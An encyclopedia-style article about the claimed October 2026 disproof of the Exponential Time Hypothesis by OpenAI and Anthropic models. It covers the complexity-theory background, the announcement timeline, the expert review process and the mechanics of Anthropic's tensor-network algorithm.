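# The October 2026 disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI and Anthropic models

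## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and why researchers relied on it

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a conjecture in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems require. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a simple kind of logical formula true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nobody proved ETH, but researchers used it as a premise in their own proofs. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds, if not thousands, of published lower bounds rest on it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved ETH by publishing an algorithm, found by an AI model, that solves 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

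### Formulas, search and running time

A Boolean variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, written x or ¬x, and a clause joins literals with "or" (∨). A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and" (∧), so an assignment of values satisfies the formula only if every clause contains at least one true literal. Here is a formula with n = 3 variables and m = 3 clauses:

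(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

The first clause fails only when all three variables are false. The second fails only when x and y are true and z is false, and the third only when x is false and the other two are true. Each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments, which leaves five.

SAT is the problem of deciding whether a CNF formula has a satisfying assignment. In k-SAT, each clause has at most k literals, so the example is an instance of 3-SAT, and it is satisfiable. #3-SAT is the problem of counting the satisfying assignments, of which the example has five. Both of the 2026 algorithms count satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero.

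The obvious method is exhaustive search, which checks all 2^n assignments. That means eight checks for three variables and about 10^30 for 100 variables.

Complexity theorists compare running times by how they grow and ignore constant factors. A running time is O(f(n)) if it stays below some fixed multiple of f(n) for all large n, and o(f(n)) if its ratio to f(n) tends to zero. Polynomial time means n^c for some constant c. Exponential time, in the sense that matters here, means 2^{cn} for some constant c above zero; 1.3^n and even 2^{0.001n} qualify. Subexponential time, written 2^{o(n)}, lies below all of these: the exponent, divided by n, tends to zero. Some sample values:

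| Running time | Kind | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | polynomial | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 2^{√n} | subexponential | 10^3 | 10^30 |
| 2^{n/log₂ n} | subexponential | 3 × 10^4 | 10^227 |
| 2^{0.386n} | exponential | 4 × 10^11 | 10^1162 |
| 2^n | exponential | 10^30 | 10^3010 |

At n = 100 the subexponential entries are smaller than the polynomial one, but by n = 10,000 they are larger. The categories describe growth only for sufficiently large n. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) stresses that a bound of the form 2^{o(n)} implies nothing about the running time at any particular input size.

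### ETH, SETH and P versus NP

For each k, let s_k be the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the numbers δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in O(2^{δn}) time. Impagliazzo and Paturi (1999) defined these numbers in *Complexity of k-SAT* and stated ETH as s_k > 0 for every k ≥ 3. This is equivalent to s_3 > 0, which means that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^{cn} time. The hypothesis starts at k = 3 because 2-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, so s_2 = 0.

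Longer clauses cannot make the problem easier, so the numbers s_k never decrease as k grows, and exhaustive search shows that they are at most 1. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that they approach 1. Equivalently, for every ε > 0 there is a k such that k-SAT takes more than 2^{(1−ε)n} time (University of Washington lecture notes). Under SETH, no fixed percentage reduction in the exponent n is possible for all clause lengths. The 1999 paper only listed this conjecture as an open problem. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2001) wrote in *On the Complexity of k-SAT* that it was reasonable to believe, given the algorithms then known.

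Both conjectures are much stronger than P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. P ≠ NP is therefore equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) calls ETH a "more quantitative" version of that claim. *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis* notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with a 3-SAT algorithm running in time n^{O(log n)}, which is far faster than ETH allows. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but the refutation of ETH leaves P versus NP open.

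Because s_3 is defined as an infimum, ETH could fail even if no single algorithm solved 3-SAT in time 2^{o(n)}. There could be a separate 2^{cn} algorithm for every c > 0, with programs that become more complicated as c shrinks and no procedure for producing the next one. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, therefore distinguishes the original hypothesis, which Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum call nonuniform ETH, from uniform ETH, the claim that no single algorithm achieves 2^{o(n)}. The original implies the uniform version, so one subexponential algorithm refutes both. *Lower Bounds on the Complexity of MSO1 Model-Checking* (2011) uses "nonuniform" differently, for the claim that even a family of algorithms, with a different one for each input length, cannot reach 2^{o(n)}. A single algorithm counts as such a family. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one explicit,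 deterministic algorithm, which refutes all three versions.

### Reductions, circuits and sparsification

Reductions extend a conjecture about 3-SAT to other problems. A reduction translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for the second problem gives a fast algorithm for the first. NP-completeness proofs can use reductions that increase the instance size by any polynomial amount. When running times are exponential, this increase, or blowup, determines which algorithms ETH rules out. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into a graph with s² vertices, an algorithm that takes 2^{√N} time on graphs with N vertices takes 2^s time on the formula. This is no better than exhaustive search, so ETH does not rule out the algorithm. Demaine (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, told students that their earlier hardness proofs had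 ignored the blowup and that ETH lets one keep track of it.

One reduction with small blowup starts from circuits. A circuit computes a single true-or-false output from its inputs through gates, each of which takes the "and", "or" or "not" of earlier values. The Tseitin encoding, as Brunner and colleagues set it out, adds a fresh variable for the output of every gate. For an "or" gate with inputs u and v and output w, the clauses

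(¬u ∨ w), (¬v ∨ w), (u ∨ v ∨ ¬w)

hold together exactly when w equals u ∨ v. An "and" gate likewise takes three clauses and a "not" gate takes two. A last clause containing only the final output variable forces the circuit to output true. A circuit with s gates thus becomes a 3-SAT formula with s new variables and at most 3s + 1 clauses. The inputs determine the value at every gate, so each input that the circuit accepts corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment, and the encoding preserves counts as well as yes-or-no answers.

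A fast 3-SAT algorithm would not necessarily speed up arbitrary computations, however, because n in the encoded formula counts gates as well as inputs. A circuit with 100 inputs and a million gates becomes a formula with about a million variables, and trying the 2^100 inputs directly may well be faster than running a subexponential algorithm on that formula. In *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?*, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane (2001) showed that circuit satisfiability, measured by the number of inputs alone, is as hard as any search problem in NP. ETH corresponds to a much more restricted problem, the satisfiability of circuits whose size is linear in the number of inputs.

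The same paper contains the tool that made ETH usable. ETH is stated in terms of the number of variables, n, but the standard reductions from 3-SAT produce instances whose size depends on the number of clauses, m, which can be on the order of n³. Impagliazzo and colleagues preferred n to the input length because n measures the length of a solution, which is what exhaustive search runs over, whereas the input length depends on how the formula is written down. They therefore needed a way to turn a lower bound in terms of n into one in terms of m.

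The sparsification lemma states that for every ε > 0 and every k, there is a constant C such that any k-SAT formula F on n variables is equivalent to the OR of at most 2^{εn} k-SAT formulas, each with at most Cn clauses. F is therefore satisfiable exactly when at least one of these formulas is. Computing them all takes 2^{εn} time, up to a polynomial factor.

The proof is a branching search that stops early. For example, a formula might contain a thousand clauses of the form (x ∨ y_i ∨ z_i), all with the same x. Impagliazzo and colleagues call this group a sunflower, with x as its heart and the remainders (y_i ∨ z_i) as its petals. A satisfying assignment must make either the heart or every petal true. The algorithm therefore makes two copies of the formula, adding the heart as a clause to one and all the petals as clauses to the other. This makes the thousand original clauses redundant in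 both copies, so the algorithm removes them. It repeats this process until no large sunflower remains. Each variable then occurs in at most a constant number of clauses, so the total number of clauses is linear in n.

The list stays short because the search has few paths. Each split adds new clauses, and only O(n) new clauses can appear along any one path, so a path has O(n) steps. A petal step adds very many clauses at once, so a path can contain only a small fraction of n such steps. The positions of the petal steps determine the path, and there are at most 2^{εn} ways to choose them.

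With sparsification, researchers can measure a formula by its clauses and state the same hypothesis with m in place of n. At most 3m variables occur in a 3-SAT formula, so a 2^{o(n)} algorithm is also a 2^{o(m)} algorithm. In the other direction, given a 2^{o(m)} algorithm, one sparsifies the formula and runs the algorithm on each formula in the resulting list. Each run takes 2^{o(n)} time because m is at most Cn, and the whole computation takes 2^{εn + o(n)} time, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The constants are enormous, but they don't affect the asymptotic argument. Lokshtanov and colleagues give a bound on the number of clauses per variable that grows as (k/ε)^{3k}, which is about 2 × 10^13 for k = 3 and ε = 0.1.

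Given the lemma, the proof that SETH implies ETH is short. Suppose ETH fails, so that s_3 = 0. For any k and any ε > 0, the lemma turns a k-SAT formula on n variables into at most 2^{εn} formulas with at most Cn clauses each. Long clauses can then be split by adding new variables, so that (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d), for example, becomes (a ∨ b ∨ t) ∧ (¬t ∨ c ∨ d). A clause of k literals needs fewer than k new variables, so each formula becomes a 3-SAT formula with at most (1 + kC)n variables. Since s_3 = 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT on N variables in 2^{δN} time, where δ = ε/(1 + kC). Up to polynomial factors, it takes at most 2^{εn} time on each formula and 2^{2εn} on the whole list. Since ε was arbitrary, s_k = 0. This holds for every k, so the limit of the sequence is 0, and SETH, which requires a limit of 1, fails too.

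### A lower bound from start to finish

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The Independent Set problem is to decide whether a given graph has an independent set of a given size. Under ETH, no algorithm solves this problem in 2^{o(N)} time on graphs with N vertices.

The argument begins with the textbook reduction from 3-SAT. Each clause becomes a triangle with one vertex for each of its three literals. Edges also join every pair of vertices with contradictory literals, such as x in one clause and ¬x in another. The example formula above gives nine vertices, nine triangle edges and six edges between contradictory literals.

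An independent set can contain at most one vertex from each triangle, so its size is at most m. A set of size m contains one literal from every clause and never both a variable and its negation, so setting those literals to true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in each clause, and choosing one such literal per clause gives an independent set of size m. In the example, taking x from the first clause, z from the next and x again from the last gives such a set. It corresponds to setting x and z to true and y to either value, which accounts for two of the five satisfying assignments.

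The graph has N = 3m vertices. Suppose Independent Set had a 2^{o(N)} algorithm. For any ε > 0, a 3-SAT formula can be sparsified into at most 2^{εn} formulas with at most Cn clauses each, where C does not depend on n. Each of these formulas gives a graph with at most 3Cn vertices, so for large n the algorithm takes at most 2^{εn} time per graph and at most 2^{2εn} in total, up to polynomial factors. Because this works for every ε > 0, s_3 = 0, which contradicts ETH.

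Without the sparsification step, the lower bound would be much weaker. A formula with about n³ clauses would give a graph with N ≈ n³ vertices, and the contradiction would rule out only algorithms running in 2^{o(N^{1/3})} time.

The bound carries over to Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of vertices that touches every edge, because the vertices outside an independent set always form a vertex cover. Course notes from EPFL (2021) give a different reduction, also with linear blowup, that produces graphs with 2n + 3m vertices and asks for a cover of size n + 2m. Since the cover size k is at most N, a 2^{o(k)} algorithm with a polynomial factor in N would also contradict ETH. This was the first step towards many results on parameterized algorithms, whose running time depends on a second number such as k as well as on the input length.

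A reduction that enlarges the instance more gives a weaker bound, but that bound may still match the best known algorithms. Lokshtanov and colleagues describe a reduction from 3-SAT to Hamiltonian Cycle on planar graphs, the problem of finding a closed tour that visits every vertex exactly once in a graph drawn without crossing edges. The reduction produces O(m²) vertices, which rules out 2^{o(√N)} time under ETH. Known algorithms take 2^{O(√N)} time. Matches like this one made ETH a practical tool, because algorithm designers could use them to decide when to stop looking for improvements.

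### Why people believed it, and who did not

The most obvious reason researchers relied on the hypothesis was that nobody had found a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. Decades of work had produced many algorithms faster than 2^n, but all of them still took c^n time for some constant c above 1.

An algorithm that Paturi, Pavel Pudlák and Francis Zane published in 1997 shows where the savings come from. It goes through the variables in random order. If a clause has been reduced to a single literal of the current variable, the algorithm sets the variable to satisfy that clause; otherwise it flips a coin. Suppose the formula has exactly one satisfying assignment. Then each variable supplies the only true literal in some clause, because changing that variable alone must make a clause false. The variable comes last among the variables of that clause with probability at least 1/k, and the algorithm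 then sets it without a coin flip if the earlier choices were right. On average, this happens for at least n/k variables. *Genesis of ETH and SETH* (Paturi, 2018) uses this idea to derive a running time of 2^{(1−1/k)n}, up to polynomial factors, which also holds for formulas with many solutions. For 3-SAT that is about 1.587^n.

Other methods lowered the base. Ingo Schiermeyer reached 1.579^n in 1993 and 1.497^n in 1996, and Uwe Schöning's random local search reached about 1.334^n in 1999. Notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics give the records as of 2019. The best randomized algorithm, a refinement of the coin-flipping method with a later analysis by Timon Hertli, took 1.3071^n, or 2^{0.386n}, with a base less than 0.03 below Schöning's. The best deterministic algorithm, by Sixue Liu, took 1.3280^n. For 4-SAT the exponent was 0.554n, and it rose towards n as clauses grew longer,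 which is the pattern behind SETH. With no limit on clause length, almost no saving remained. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, lists the best bound as roughly 2^{n−o(n)}.

Experiments also supported the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi cited measurements of a standard search heuristic whose running time on the hardest 3-SAT instances grew as about 2^{n/17} (2^{n/19.5} in the journal version). This exponent is far smaller than in any proved bound, but it is still proportional to n.

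This is evidence about known methods, and a sequence of constants whose fall slows near 1.3 does not show that the true limit is above 1. Impagliazzo and Paturi relied more on a structural argument. Through sparsification, a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in SNP, a large class that includes graph colouring with any fixed number of colours. It would also give one for Independent Set, Clique and Vertex Cover. Researchers had worked on these problems separately, with different techniques, and had found no subexponential algorithm for any of them. Impagliazzo and Paturi took this as "at least intuitive evidence" that none existed.

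Researchers also trusted ETH because it explained known results. Paturi said in his 2018 lectures that, to be useful, the hypothesis should account for the known complexities of many problems, ideally with lower bounds that match the best algorithms. It often did. It also helped explain why satisfiability gets harder in practice as clauses get longer, since Impagliazzo and Paturi proved that, if ETH holds, s_k must keep rising as k grows.

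Some researchers doubted ETH, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed it. In a 2012 lecture Impagliazzo said they had deliberately chosen the word "hypothesis" over "conjecture" because they thought ETH and SETH were about as likely to be false as true. In 2018 Ryan Williams put the probability that P = NP at 20%, which limited his confidence in ETH to at most 80%, since ETH implies P ≠ NP. The abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* presents both hypotheses as fruitful whether true or false, because either answer gives a unified picture of many NP-complete problems.

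Lokshtanov and colleagues argued that ETH-based lower bounds were useful even to researchers who did not believe ETH. Anyone who beat such a bound would also have a kind of satisfiability algorithm that nobody had managed to find. A researcher stuck on a colouring problem, for example, could conclude that the obstacle lay in satisfiability itself and that clever ideas about colouring were unlikely to help.

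## The announcements of 26 October 2026 and the experts asked to examine them

On Monday, 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a satisfiability algorithm of the kind that ETH ruled out. OpenAI's paper was titled *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and Anthropic's was titled *A 2^{o(n)} time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Both companies also released proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. OpenAI announced two other results alongside its disproof, one in mathematics and one in physics. It had asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organize groups to examine all three results.

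### From the model's output to publication

*OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (Zhang [张], 2026), a Chinese news report of 27 October, gives the fullest set of dates. It has separate dates for when a model produced a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and when the Lean version was complete. The table combines these with the publication dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | An OpenAI model proves that Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object |
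| 18 September | The physics proof extends to quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong nuclear force |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts on other open problems |
| 16 October | An OpenAI model disproves ETH in prose; the Lean version of the physics proofs is complete |
| 17 October | The Lean version of the ETH disproof is complete |
| 18 October | An OpenAI model proves the local smoothing conjecture, on how waves focus |
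| 19 October | The Lean version of that proof is complete |
| 25 October | Date on the ETH manuscript that OpenAI released |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces all three results; Anthropic publishes its 3-SAT algorithm |

The ETH disproof and the proof about waves each took a day to formalize. The Lean version of the QCD proof was finished four weeks after the proof itself. OpenAI announced the ETH disproof nine days after its Lean version was finished, and used at least part of that time to contact the experts about the result.

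Less is on record about Anthropic. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates both announcements to 26 October and "the core discovery" to 16 October, without distinguishing between the companies. OpenAI's model found its disproof on 16 October, so that date probably applies only to OpenAI. Two days after the announcements, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that OpenAI had announced its proof first and Anthropic had released its paper later. His post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), appeared on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch.

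Twenty days before the announcements, on the evening of 6 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub. The next day, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow described them as solutions to 372 major open problems. OpenAI's own description was more cautious. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that each of the 372 results either settles a problem or makes substantial progress on one.

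Three of the results Fortnow picked out were in theoretical computer science. One proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to an optimization problem. Another showed that random choices give no extra power to computations with very little memory. The third was an algorithm that multiplies n × n matrices in about n^{2.25} steps, where the schoolbook method takes n³. The model found the disproof of ETH ten days later, and OpenAI added the new paper to the same GitHub repository.

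Fortnow also noted that the system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. If the 372 results are the successes, OpenAI must have given it more than 3,700 problems. A list of published proofs leaves out the failures, and someone who reads only the ETH paper learns little about how many other hypotheses the model tried and failed to resolve.

### The models, the prompts and the human share

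OpenAI credited the disproof to an internal model. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Samoilova [Самойлова], 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1, reported the same and added that the internal model behind the 6 October results was still unavailable to the public. Outside researchers could therefore check the proof but not rerun the search that produced it.

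The human contribution is clearer for the 6 October release than for the ETH disproof. OpenAI stated then that almost all of the results came from a single agent, a model working through a task by itself over many steps, in response to a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports this slightly more weakly, as "most" of the results. Someone at OpenAI still chose the problems and decided which outputs to publish. The ETH disproof did not exist yet, so the statement cannot establish how it was found, but it does make a largely unaided discovery plausible.

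The cost is uncertain for the same reason. In *Community and Company*, Huiberts cites OpenAI's figure of an average of three hours of model time per result for the October manuscripts. If the disproof of ETH was typical, it took about that long. The total for 372 results would be about 1,100 hours, excluding time spent on problems the model failed to solve. An hour of model time also has no fixed price, because the price depends on the hardware and on how many copies of the model run at once.

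The ETH paper runs to 67 pages and lists "OPENAI" as its only author, according to *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post from an account named hermes-bot. Readers of a long proof usually put their questions to its authors, and a corporate byline leaves unclear who would answer them. Huiberts objects to this in the October manuscripts. She thinks that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, to separate the new ideas from the known ones and to credit the people who had the known ones, and that OpenAI left that work to others.

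### Two disproofs on one day

OpenAI and Anthropic announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which had stood since 1999, on the same day. Both Samoilova and Voss describe the discoveries as independent. The papers use different algorithms, which makes copying very unlikely. This difference is weaker evidence that Anthropic's model began its search before anyone at the company had heard that ETH was false.

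An earlier case shows why. OpenAI had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a problem in combinatorial geometry open since 1946. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* recounts that Anthropic employees then tried their own model, Claude Mythos, on the same problem. They gave it to several isolated copies of the model, had one copy summarize their approaches, and passed the summary to further copies that worked independently. Mythos solved the problem, often by a different route from OpenAI's model. The Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas called its argument a "cute, simple proof" and took it as a sign that models could already make many discoveries that nobody had yet asked them for.

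Knowing that a conjecture is false makes a disproof easier to find, because nobody has to spend effort trying to prove the conjecture. This would have helped a good deal with ETH, since most researchers expected it to hold. But the timing also has a simple explanation that doesn't require a leak. Both companies were setting their models to work on famous open problems in the autumn of 2026, and ETH was an obvious choice. Once both companies' models could solve it, the two solutions were likely to arrive close together. The publication dates alone don't show whether there was a leak, because a company that hears of a rival's announcement can bring forward a paper it has already finished.

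### How the shepherd process worked

OpenAI explained its new procedure in its 26 October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still had to become scientific understanding, and said it was changing how it released results in response to feedback from academics.

Before publication, OpenAI told experts in each of the three fields what its models had produced and asked them to act as shepherds, who would bring together groups of specialists to work through the results. The experts also advised OpenAI on whether and how to release the material, recommending a different strategy for each field. OpenAI then published or withheld the manuscripts as they had advised, and the groups began their examination.

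OpenAI was advised to publish the local smoothing result, and it put the model's output on GitHub. It also put the ETH paper and its Lean proof there. The shepherds for the ETH result were Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their group took on checking the result and explaining it.

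The three experts had doubted ETH long before the disproof, so their decades of work building on it were less likely to bias them against a refutation. They also knew the older algorithms and why those had not reached subexponential time, which one needs to know to find the new idea in a 67-page manuscript.

A more serious concern is that OpenAI chose the people who would examine its own work. The terms of the arrangement partly addressed this. The three took no payment and signed no non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI could not stop them from publishing any error they found. They also wrote an open letter to their colleagues, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* (TCS stands for theoretical computer science). They began by explaining that OpenAI had told them of "a claimed refutation" and planned to release the supporting documents. "Our names may appear in connection with that release",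 they wrote, and they wanted to explain how they saw their role and invite others to take part.

Zhang reports that the three did not want anyone to read their involvement as an endorsement or as certification that the proof was correct. They argued that a result this important needed careful, independent scrutiny, and that other researchers had to be able to reconstruct the argument, challenge it and build on it.

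Because of that last requirement, the experts still had work to do after Lean had checked the proof. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its formal definitions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what complexity theorists mean by ETH, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* the day after the announcement. A line-by-line check also does little to show which step broke a barrier that had held since 1999, or whether the same step would speed up an algorithm for another problem.

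### Why the physics stayed private

The physics group was led by David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics. It instead advised OpenAI to withhold the AI-generated material for the time being, and OpenAI did so. The withheld proofs concern the existence of QCD and of a completed version of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces other than gravity. They include a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

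OpenAI had held the first of these proofs since 9 September, almost four weeks before the October release, and the Lean version had been complete for ten days when the company announced it, so a missing formalization was not the reason for holding the material back. The delay gave Gross's group time with the proofs before anyone else could write about them. It also meant that physicists outside the group knew a proof existed but could not study it, whereas anyone could download the ETH paper that afternoon and look for mistakes.

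### A change from OpenAI's earlier releases

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026), OpenAI's major mathematical results that autumn began in September with an internal system's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. The large release followed in early October.

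The 6 October release differed from this one in scale as much as in courtesy. Readers received hundreds of manuscripts from many fields overnight, and Fortnow had Claude, Anthropic's model, build a web page so that people could find the results in theoretical computer science. Three weeks later OpenAI announced three results, each of which a group of specialists had known about in advance. Such a group can work through one 67-page paper, but the same arrangement probably would not have worked for 722 manuscripts, because few people are able to judge each one and they have other work.

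Anthropic put its paper and Lean proof in a public GitHub repository and left it to interested readers to check them. In their accounts of the two releases, Fortnow and Samoilova mention only one organized group of examiners, the one OpenAI had approached. This difference in review mattered less than it might have, because a researcher who doubted that ETH was false would have had to find errors in two separate proofs.

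### The examination after publication

By 28 October, two researchers outside the group, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each followed up on the companies' papers with a new proof, without waiting for the group. Both aimed for a simple argument and accepted a slower algorithm than the original, which is sensible when the goal is to understand why ETH fails. Fortnow, who had not checked OpenAI's proof himself, already considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false and advised readers to start with O'Donnell's version.

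O'Donnell's text also passed on a first consequence, which Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed. It concerns nondeterministic machines, which are allowed to guess and then check their guesses. An ordinary machine that simulates T steps of such a computation by trying every guess needs 2^{O(T)} time. The new algorithm reduces this to

2^{O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T))}

for Turing machines with several tapes, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The exponent is now smaller than T by a factor that grows, though very slowly. Two days after the announcement, then, people had reconstructed the argument and built on it, as the shepherds had asked in their letter.

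The formal examination moved more slowly. A news report of 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), still described the experts' judgement as pending. On 15 November OpenAI started a science blog and promised, in *Our new blog for science*, to publish researchers' accounts of how to check AI-assisted work and where a method falls short. By 28 November there was a simpler, elementary refutation of ETH, which the mathematician John D. Cook presented in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

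## How Anthropic's algorithm counts solutions in subexponential time

Anthropic's algorithm turns a formula into a network of large tables whose combined sum is the number of satisfying assignments, and computes that sum recursively. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before the public announcements, using 14 million output tokens (the units in which a model writes) and no human input. The company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Voss gave the same date for the core discovery.

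Anthropic also posted the paper on Hexagon, a website that labels papers by how they were produced. The paper's label there lists the text as primarily AI-generated and human understanding of it as "some parts". Outside Anthropic, Ruhollah Majdoddin soon worked through the construction and supplied explicit constants in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, with a good deal of help from Claude models. *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, by the blogger Siggy (2026), gives general readers a rough outline of why ETH fails.

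### From a formula to a clique sum

A tensor network is a graph with a table of numbers at each node. Each edge takes a value, and the values on a node's edges select one entry from its table. Contracting the network means multiplying the selected entries for each assignment of values to the edges, then adding up the products.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026), which builds on OpenAI's theorem, gives a simple way to write the number of satisfying assignments in this form. Each variable becomes a node with an edge to every clause that contains it, and each edge carries one bit. A variable's table has a 1 where all its edges carry the same bit and a 0 elsewhere. A clause's table has a 1 where the bits satisfy the clause and a 0 elsewhere. The product of the table entries is 1 for each setting of the edge bits that represents a satisfying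 assignment and 0 for every other setting, so the contraction equals the number of satisfying assignments.

Anthropic's network has only clauses at its nodes. Each occurrence of a variable has its own copy of the variable's value, and equality tests make the copies agree. For a variable that occurs d times, the algorithm puts the occurrences in some order and tests each against the next, which takes d − 1 tests. A k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses of k literals each has km occurrences, so it needs km − n tests if every variable occurs at least once. The algorithm then divides the clauses into groups and makes each group a node. An edge carries one bit for each test between its two groups.

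The example from the first section, (x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z), is small enough to do by hand. Let the three clauses be nodes A, B and C. Every variable occurs in all three and needs two tests. Test x between A and B and between B and C, y between B and C and between C and A, and z between C and A and between A and B. Each pair of nodes now shares two bits, so each table is a 4 × 4 matrix. This is the one for A:

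| A | x, z = 00 | x, z = 01 | x, z = 10 | x, z = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y, z = 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y, z = 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y, z = 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y, z = 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns stand for the bits that A shares with B, and the rows for the bits that A shares with C. Half the entries are 0 because their two copies of z have different values. The entry for x = y = z = 0 is also 0 because that assignment violates the clause.

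With p, q and r for the strings on the three edges, the contraction is

Z = Σ A[p, q] · B[q, r] · C[r, p],

which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix product ABC. The diagonal entries are 1, 2, 1 and 1. Each is the number of values of x that satisfy the formula for one choice of y and z, and they add up to the five satisfying assignments.

The general problem is the clique sum. There are K nodes, every pair of nodes shares a string of λ bits, and each node v has an arbitrary table W_v indexed by the K − 1 strings on its edges:

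Z = Σ over all edge strings of Π_v W_v(strings on the edges at v).

There are S = λK(K − 1)/2 edge bits, and trying every combination takes about 2^S steps. If a method takes about 2^{eS} steps, e is its exponent per edge bit. Refuting ETH requires e to tend to zero as K grows.

The translation at first increases the number of bits, from n for an assignment to km − n for the edges. For 3-SAT with 4.26 clauses per variable, close to where random formulas are hardest, the edges have 11.78n bits. A clique-sum method therefore beats exhaustive search on the original formula only if e is below about 0.085.

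The tables can hold any integers, so the method can do more than count solutions. For example, each table entry can be M^j, where M is a number above 2^n and j is the number of clauses at that node that the entry's values satisfy. The base-M digits of Z then give the number of assignments that satisfy exactly k clauses, for every k. Majdoddin shows that the recursion can compute all these numbers for a 3-SAT formula in 2^{O(m/√log m)} time.

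### Why direct contraction stays exponential

The obvious way to contract a network is to merge nodes two at a time, summing over the strings between them. Each merge produces a new table indexed by the strings that still lead out of the merged group, and in a complete graph these tables become enormous.

Whatever the order of merging, some table is indexed by at least 4/9 of all the edge bits, so the exponent cannot fall below 4/9, however large K is. Such a table can be found by starting from the final group of all K nodes and undoing the merges, always keeping the larger part. The first group with at most 2K/3 nodes has at least K/3, because it is the larger part of a group with more than 2K/3. At least (K/3)(2K/3) = 2K²/9 edges lead out of it, and the bits of those edges index its table. The whole graph has about K²/2 edges, which gives the fraction 4/9.

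Another family of methods, from fast matrix multiplication, writes Z as a sum of products with one factor per table, where each factor is a linear function of its table. If the nodes are split into two equal halves, about K²/4 edges, half of the total, run between them. The clique sum pairs every combination of strings on one side with the same combination on the other, so the matrix it forms between the halves has full rank. Each product contributes rank one, so at least 2 to the power S/2 products are needed, and the exponent is at least 1/2.

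Neither limit applies to algorithms in general. Any algorithm has to read the tables, but this only requires e to be at least 2/K, which tends to zero as K grows. This left open the possibility of a different algorithm with e between 2/K and 4/9.

### Rewriting the equality tests as a signed sum

Anthropic's algorithm writes Z as a sum of many networks, some with a minus sign, and contracts each in an order that takes little computation for that network. Majdoddin calls this a signed network sum. Merging in a fixed order is the special case with one network, and rank-based methods are the case in which the networks have no edges.

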